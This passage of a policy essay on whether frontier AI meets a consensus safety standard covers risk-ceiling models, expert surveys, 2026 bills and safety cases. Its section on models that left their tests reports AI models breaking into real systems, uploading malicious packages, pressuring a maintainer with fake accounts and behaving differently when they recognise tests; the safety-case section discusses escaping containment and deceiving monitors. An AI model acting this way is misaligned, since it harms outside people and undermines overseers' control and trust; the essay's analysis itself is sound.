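The models so far treat the rate of safety progress as given. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan asks where that progress comes from and what happens if nobody knows how fast it will be. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to cap the chance of catastrophe in any month and to limit how late each new level of AI may arrive. The regulator limits delay because a rival might otherwise take the lead, although the rival is not in the model.

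These numbers are subjective estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task. There is a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during those months. The ceiling on this risk is about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies. No milestone may be delayed by more than 12 months, because the Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up.

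Without any safety research, the most advanced system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. If the companies devote all their computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The regulator has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the task takes longer than that (17.2 divided by 0.57 is about 30), and the promises fail under any policy.

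Building the AI also takes computing power, so a workable plan needs somewhat better research than this minimum. In Gan's plan, companies spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year they have four times as much. An eighth of that is enough to develop AI as fast as half of their computing power would have allowed at the start, and the rest still goes to safety research.

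This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and they get no services for the first 30 months. If the regulator can be sure that research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value under a gentler plan, and the risk is also about 8 percent.

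An 8 percent chance of losing control of AI for good would still fail any reasonable consensus standard. The plan shows what people could achieve within a year's delay, and the delay is a year because of the rival, not because anyone judged 8 percent safe enough. A monthly ceiling on risk is also a weak guarantee by itself. A risk just below 4.9 percent in each of 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, and the plan does much better only because its risk is far below the ceiling most of the time.

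The results also depend on whether lessons from today's systems apply to later ones. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless as AI advances, the plan works only if research is more productive than Gan assumes. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because companies spend longer operating dangerous systems. In one such example, a limit on companies' development spending raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

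Gan and Bostrom give different advice about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year's pause is at the beginning, when existing systems are not very dangerous and everything learned protects all the later ones. Bostrom prefers to pause near the end, when researchers can study the system that matters. In Gan's model, a later pause, after about nine months, is better if improvements in AI make safety research three times as productive and half of the early lessons also go out of date. Neither pause would keep risk within the monthly ceiling, because a year of extra research is too little to protect later development if companies then return to their usual, small safety effort. Under the conditions that make a later pause better, a ceiling about three times as high could be met, but only if the pause started between months 13.5 and 15.8, later than would otherwise be best.

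### How fast safety improves

All of these results depend on how much safer AI becomes with each month of waiting. The table shows the break-even for a one-year wait, meaning the share of the remaining risk that a year of research must remove to make the wait worthwhile, first if only existing people count and then if 100 billion future people count too.

| Current chance of extinction | Existing people only | With 100 billion future people |
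|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 75% | 6% |
| 0.5% | Waiting never pays | 11% |

When the risk is high, waiting is justified even if research reduces it slowly, whether or not we count future generations. As the risk falls, each further year of research has to remove a larger share of what remains to justify the delay. If only people now alive count, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 0.75 percent. A consensus standard with a limit of one in 10,000, let alone one in a million, would keep the ban in place long after that. Its supporters therefore need a reason other than extending the lives of people now alive, such as the value of future generations, a wish that humanity should survive, or the view that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent.

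Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of the later danger, which is about 64 percent a year. He derived this by treating strict safety reviews as a one-year pause and using the AI Futures Project's guess that they would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell at that rate, the best choice under Bostrom's formula would be to wait about three years and launch at a risk of about 2 percent. At a tenth of that rate, it would be to wait more than nine years and launch at a risk of 19 percent. This comparison is rough because the two models define risk differently, but a tenfold error in such a guess would not be surprising.

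How fast safety knowledge grows also depends on what people do while they wait. In Gan's model, if companies use all their computers to serve customers during a pause, they gain safety knowledge at half the normal speed, by watching their existing systems. Moving the computers from development to safety research more than doubles the normal speed. Devoting every computer to safety, twenty times the usual share, less than triples it, because researchers learn less from each additional experiment. A legislature that bans building and funds no research would therefore get the slowest progress while still bearing all the harms of delay.

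Evidence about the rate is valuable even before it makes anything safer. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out only research less than 69 percent as productive as assumed must impose the plan that gives up 13 percent of five-year services. With enough evidence to rule out anything below the assumed productivity, the regulator can choose the plan that gives up 4.1 percent. Companies could start collecting such evidence now by recording how well each safety method works on one generation of AI and testing whether it still works on the next.

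## Do experts agree that frontier AI is safe?

Every calculation of when to launch AI starts from an estimate of the danger, and specialists' estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. The consensus standard requires experts to agree that the danger is very small, though not on a precise figure. That agreement is harder to establish for frontier AI than for a particle collider, because "frontier AI" means whichever general-purpose systems are most capable at the time. A researcher may think that the models now on sale could not cause a catastrophe, have doubts about the ones companies will train next year, and expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but in most surveys the questions are about "AI" as a whole.

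### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known figures are from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences or in journals. One question was about the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities.

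AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought the questions promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence. In its defence, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that respondents received one of three versions of the question at random, and that the median answer to each version was 5 or 10 percent. So small changes in wording made little difference, but this does not show how the people who declined would have answered. Self-selection can matter a great deal. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5 percent before the event began.

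A larger survey seems to contradict these results. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to complete a questionnaire (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started it, but the final data include only 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited. Of these, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought that the risks are greater. Asked for the one thing that most worried them, only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named about three times as often.

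This fairly corrects the impression that AI researchers think mainly about extinction, but it is not evidence that they consider AI safe. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry more about unemployment because it seems almost certain. The question about benefits also lets people weigh a danger against a gain, which the consensus standard forbids. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of that group gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. In the 2024 survey, which took place before reasoning models, four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent favoured it (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer poll in which more than half of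 the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. For AI with dangerous capabilities, their mean estimate was 21.5 percent if governments and companies took no new precautions and 12 percent if they took pragmatic ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first estimate, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual answers may have been much further apart. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

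But "catastrophic" in this study includes any financial loss above $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina did about that much damage in 2005 without threatening civilisation, so these percentages are weak evidence about harms that society could not recover from.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from specialists in industry, academia and policy, used a stricter definition in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

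| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Humanity might recover from losing a tenth of its people, so extinction should be less likely. An earlier tournament, held in 2022, gives a rough idea of how much less likely. Experts on various global dangers put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and the chance of extinction at 6 percent, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups therefore considered extinction between a ninth and about a third as likely as catastrophe. If the same ratios hold for AI, the 2 percent in the slow scenario implies a chance of extinction by 2100 between about 0.2 and 0.6 percent. That is at least twenty times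 a limit of one in 10,000, and the implied chance in the rapid scenario is five times as high. Only the figure for slow progress by 2030 is close to the limit.

Many people outside the field are also concerned. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of a 2026 survey of American national security practitioners, reports that 61 percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept in pushing to keep American leadership in AI.

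### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some broader existential catastrophe, and that estimates depend heavily on what people assume about technical progress and institutions. People's worries also vary with their expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

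The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to resolve experts' disagreement through discussion among 22 people, half of them "concerned" about AI and half "sceptical". The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither side moved much after long discussion, which suggests that the dispute is not only about words or missing information. The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

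That is discouraging for a standard that relies on waiting for agreement, since a few years of evidence may leave both sides roughly where they started. But the two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, greatly reduce the population or make people's lives very bad in that time. They disagreed mostly about how soon the danger would arrive, and evidence about that has accumulated quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that the experts on its panel had, within nine months, raised their expectations of AI's impact.

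Researchers also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. In recursive self-improvement, AI does much of the work of designing its successors, and each generation may build the next one faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a study in which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers about this, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could define a useful point at which to stop. "The more concrete your red line," one said, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it was meant to prevent. This is also a problem for a consensus standard, because experts would struggle to agree that a step is safe without agreeing on which steps are dangerous.

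The closest thing to an official statement of expert opinion is the *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred specialists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its February 2026 edition found that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Experts disagree about later systems. The first edition, in 2025, reported that some consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it improbable but serious enough to prepare for. The methods for managing these risks are also unsettled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and list unsolved problems at every stage of risk management, including how to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

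### What the developers say

Under a consensus standard, the companies that build frontier AI would have to make the case that it is safe. In 2026, they and their employees mostly said that they could not yet do so. In July, staff at several leading companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 employees supported the call, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*. Fortune (2026) reports that they were especially worried about recursive self-improvement combined with misalignment, where an AI's goals differ from those its developers intended. A flaw in one generation of AI could then pass to the next before people noticed it.

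In August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that a model had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its own safety framework. The model may not have had those capabilities, but the consensus standard forbids building when a danger cannot be ruled out.

The warnings became blunter in September. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at above 10 percent, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower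 progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, according to Isaac's New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026).

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believed their company's strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

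Outsiders should treat these statements with some caution. Safety researchers tend to be pessimists, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. The leaders who called for a slower pace were still competing. However, people who build a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and admitting that a model may be unsafe to release can cost a company a lot of money. The builders' doubts are therefore stronger evidence than their reassurances would have been.

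### Models that left their tests

Several of these worries followed real incidents. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Another incident involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel on AI treated it as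 evidence about the risk of losing human control, in a brief cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July is more troubling, because confusion about what was real does not seem to explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. When it later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When the testers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the results do not show whether they have become safer or only better at recognising tests (UK AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment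 failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. Scribner lists what an AI would need to cause one, including the ability to plan long term, hide its actions, gain access to real systems and resist being shut down. The incidents are evidence about access and, in the British case, about deception. They do not show that any model sought power or could have kept running for long while people tried to stop it.

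These incidents matter more for the burden of proof. To show that training and testing a model is safe, a developer would naturally argue that the model cannot reach anything outside the laboratory, or that it would not attack a real person if it could. Both claims proved false in some cases, the first at more than one company. As with the Castle Bravo bomb, the people in charge had overlooked something ordinary. A safety argument for a much more capable model would need to hold even if its developer made the same kind of mistake.

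### Do the sceptics affirm safety?

Many able researchers think talk of extinction is badly exaggerated. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, says that any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Even Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are reporting a gut feeling. The sceptics have a good point. Nobody has a method for deriving the probability of extinction, so a median of 5 percent, even from thousands of people, is a summary of guesses rather than a measurement.

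Some sceptics doubt that current methods can lead to superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, 76 percent of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That confidence has quickly weakened. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, reports that academics are still more cautious than others about predictions, but that it is now very hard to find a concrete task they are sure AI will not do soon.

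A more durable form of scepticism is compatible with rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that how quickly AI affects the world will depend less on its capabilities than on people and organisations, which change slowly. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

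If they are right, society will have time to notice problems and respond to them, which makes a sudden catastrophe less likely. But this is not a claim that building more powerful AI is safe. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, so their optimism depends partly on work that has not been done. Their argument about slow adoption applies better to AI that companies sell to customers than to a model that escapes during testing, because nobody has to adopt that model before it can do harm.

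The sceptics would do better to argue that the requirement doesn't apply, because runaway AI is too speculative to count as a credible catastrophe, than to claim that developers have met the burden of proof. Physicists could say the same about many fears of particle colliders, but the argument is harder to make about AI because so many specialists, including people who build the systems, consider the danger realistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, even describes a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. That seems too strong given how many sceptics there are, though there is wide support for taking the possibility seriously.

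### Today's models, the next ones and superintelligence

Experts agree most about the models the public can already use. Hardly anyone thinks these could end civilisation by themselves, although they can help criminals and make serious mistakes. But the companies' strongest models are no longer public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that companies use frontier models internally before releasing them, and that recent incidents involved unreleased models. Outside scientists cannot agree that a model is safe if they cannot examine it, and the people who can examine these models are divided.

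Experts disagree much more about the next generations of models. The median expert on the forecasting panel gives a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid. Marcus Williams of OpenAI has reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70 percent if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not coordinate a slowdown (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). With estimates this far apart, experts have no consensus on whether the next models are safe or dangerous.

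Nearly all experts agree that nobody has shown how to build superintelligence safely. Worried researchers say so directly, and most sceptics argue that superintelligence is distant or unlikely rather than offering a way to control it. Whether anyone could ever build it safely remains an open question. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, but Scher and colleagues want a halt only until researchers have solved the critical problems, so they evidently think a solution may exist.

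Frontier AI therefore fails the consensus standard for the next models and for superintelligence, and the relevant experts lack the access to judge unreleased models. This conclusion does not depend on how anyone pools the probabilities, since even the more optimistic medians are too high over the longer term. We don't know how far the field is from a consensus, because none of these surveys asked experts how confident they are that a particular system, built and tested in a stated way, has less than a stated chance of causing a catastrophe. A poll that asked this every year would show whether experts were moving towards agreement, and on which systems first.

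## How would the standard work as a rule for frontier AI?

The closest thing to a legal text for a consensus standard on AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would not cover less capable systems, so it is narrower than a rule for all frontier AI.

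### What the Statement leaves open

The statement's first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatures are evidence of unusually wide political support, but they don't measure scientific opinion, because researchers who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign.

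The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is close to direct support for a consensus standard. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got this number from the 5 percent who supported the current unregulated development of AI, but a person can want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

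Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But it is a moratorium that ends when someone meets a condition, and how long it lasts depends on details that the statement omits: which scientists count, how many must agree, how small the remaining danger must be, who announces the agreement and how to measure public buy-in. Some of this vagueness was probably necessary to get Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser to sign the same sentence, much as vague wording let the delegates in Cairo all endorse "reproductive rights".

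The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release uses "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet the second definition years before the first, so the choice of definition would affect when the prohibition starts to matter.

Taken literally, the phrase "will be done" requires agreement about how particular people will behave, which depends on inspectors, budgets and competitors as well as on algorithms. Computer scientists might agree that a safe design exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it. A workable rule would therefore probably have to lift the prohibition for one project at a time.

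### The American bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

Three weeks later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), whose two main parts are a ban and a pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence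 Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader because it included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The pause would apply to work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and GPT-4 probably exceeded it in 2023. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate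 death penalty".

A board of experts would advise the department, but neither the bill's ban nor its pause depends on experts agreeing. The ban would continue even if every AI researcher came to think superintelligence was safe, and the pause could end while most of them still thought advanced AI was dangerous. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

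### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill, and that bills of this type very rarely become law. More than 70 members of both Houses, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government refused, though it was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

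The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence by how dangerous a system is, not how intelligent it is. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage Britain's security by neutralising, circumventing or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would also make it a crime to work deliberately on improving an AI's ability to do any of the following without meaningful human direction: break into computers, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire money on a large scale or develop weapons. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could pay up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is more.

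The draft also prohibits automated AI research, but an AI may help with research as long as a person has specified or approved the objectives, designs and methods before each important stage. This approval could become a formality, with an employee clicking "approve" on hundreds of designs a day. The draft's definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research doesn't include those words.

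### Who decides, and what lifts the bar

Besides the Statement and the two bills, other approaches include a treaty and licensing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and track the specialised chips it needs until researchers have solved the critical safety problems. A government could also require a licence for every large training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability.

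Finally, companies set their own thresholds. They list dangerous abilities, test each new model for them, and promise stronger safeguards or a halt if a model reaches a given level. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind.

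| Proposal | What it bars | At which stage | Who decides | What lifts the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Development | Not stated | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence, and systems with any listed "precursor" trait | Development, possession and deployment | Department of AI and the courts | Only a new law |
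| Sanders–Casar pause | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Development | Department of AI | A staffed department with clear rules; companies then need charters |
| ControlAI's draft for Britain | Systems able to overpower the state, and steps towards them | Development, deployment and operation | Home Secretary and the courts | Only a new law |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | Training above a set scale, and research towards superintelligence | Research and training | Treaty members | Solutions to the critical safety problems |
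| Licence for training | Large training runs without permission | Before training | Regulator | Approval of that run |
| Company thresholds | Further work on, or release of, a model with a listed ability | During or after training | The company | Safeguards that the company considers adequate |

Only the Statement and the treaty make lifting the prohibition depend on what people have learned about safety in general. A training licence might apply a similar test to one model at a time, if the regulator demanded enough evidence.

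Sanders's office complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to keep its promises. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August, according to Axios. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and restart. Casar objects that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

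The timing of approval also matters a great deal. Final approval before public deployment, as in the American bill, would have come too late for the models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. If approval were required before training, there would be no model to test. A regulator could use evidence from smaller models to approve training up to a stated level of ability, then require new evidence before the company continued. The regulator would have to be willing to stop a half-finished model on which the company had already spent billions. American regulators had the same problem with the Fermi 1 reactor.

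### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long relied on safety cases for nuclear plants and extended them to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The developer writes the case and so bears the burden of proof from the start.

An AI company would first make a safety claim that, unlike "our model is safe," is specific enough to be proven wrong. For example, it could claim that training a particular model, on particular computers with no internet connection, has less than a one in 100,000 chance of letting the model escape the company's control.

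The argument then divides the claim into parts that people can check separately. Suppose the model can escape only if it tries to, the barriers around it fail, and the people or programs monitoring it do not stop it in time. If the chances of these events are one in 10, one in 100 and one in 100, the chance that all three happen is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

The company needs evidence for each number. The company might place the model in situations where it has a reason and an opportunity to escape, hire outsiders to attack the barriers, and have another AI try to get forbidden actions past the monitors.

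Reviewers who did not write the case then look for mistakes. In this example, they should ask whether the three parts are independent, because a model capable enough to get through the barriers may also be good at deceiving monitors. If the monitors would miss half of such attempts instead of one in 100, the chance of escape rises to one in 2,000, fifty times the stated limit. Reviewers have to reopen the case whenever the company changes the model or its surroundings.

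OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had adopted safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. It trains frontier models without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures could be good evidence for a safety case, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, so a reviewer should be much more interested in how long it takes to detect a problem. According to Sanders's office, the company took nearly two weeks to notice that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own earlier in the year.

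Safety cases have failed badly before. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for that type of aircraft the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They were documenting a conclusion they already believed, which is also how John Ellis described the reviews of the Large Hadron Collider.

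### As low as reasonably practicable

A safety case needs a standard to meet, and in Britain the standard is usually that the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel, an English court explained that this means an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the danger it removes.

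Suppose a precaution would remove a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 100 people. It would save 0.1 lives on average, and British officials value preventing a death at very roughly £2 million, so the benefit is about £200,000. A company would have to take the precaution if it cost £300,000, but probably not if it cost £10 million.

The test is strict when applied to extinction. Removing a one in a million chance of killing 8.2 billion people would save 8,200 lives on average, worth about £16 billion at the same value per life. An AI company could hardly cite cost as a reason to refuse a precaution that achieved this. If a year's delay reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be about £16 trillion, roughly five times Britain's annual national income.

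But very dangerous things can also pass the test. If a model had an 8 percent chance of ending civilisation and nobody knew how to reduce that risk, it would already be as low as reasonably practicable. British regulators therefore add an upper limit that applies whatever the benefits. For members of the public, the limit is a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, which is acceptable for a chemical plant with a few thousand neighbours. For a technology that could kill everyone in the world at once, the same limit would allow 820,000 expected deaths a year. A rule for frontier AI would need a far lower limit, with the duty to reduce risks further applying below it. Gan's model of risk ceilings also sets such a limit, though a much looser one.

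### Could a safety case replace consensus?

A safety case would solve one of the Statement's worst problems, that it is unclear exactly what scientists are supposed to agree on. A panel could ask experts whether they accept a particular claim about a particular model, and those who did not would have to identify the step in the argument they rejected. The developer would also learn what evidence was missing.

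By itself, though, a safety case shows only that its author and reviewers are satisfied. When the reviewers work for the developer, as in a company's internal process, it is weaker than an ordinary drug approval. It could reasonably stand in for consensus if outside specialists from several fields reviewed it, could see the evidence, and could block it with an objection the developer could not answer. Such a review would be a practical way to find out whether there is a consensus.

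How well the standard would work depends on which safety arguments a developer can make. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to test and works for weak models. Almost by definition, it can't be made for superintelligence, and controls designed by people may not hold against a system that outperforms them at nearly everything. That leaves arguments that the model or its AI advisers can be trusted. These are hard to test when newer models more often mention that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute found.

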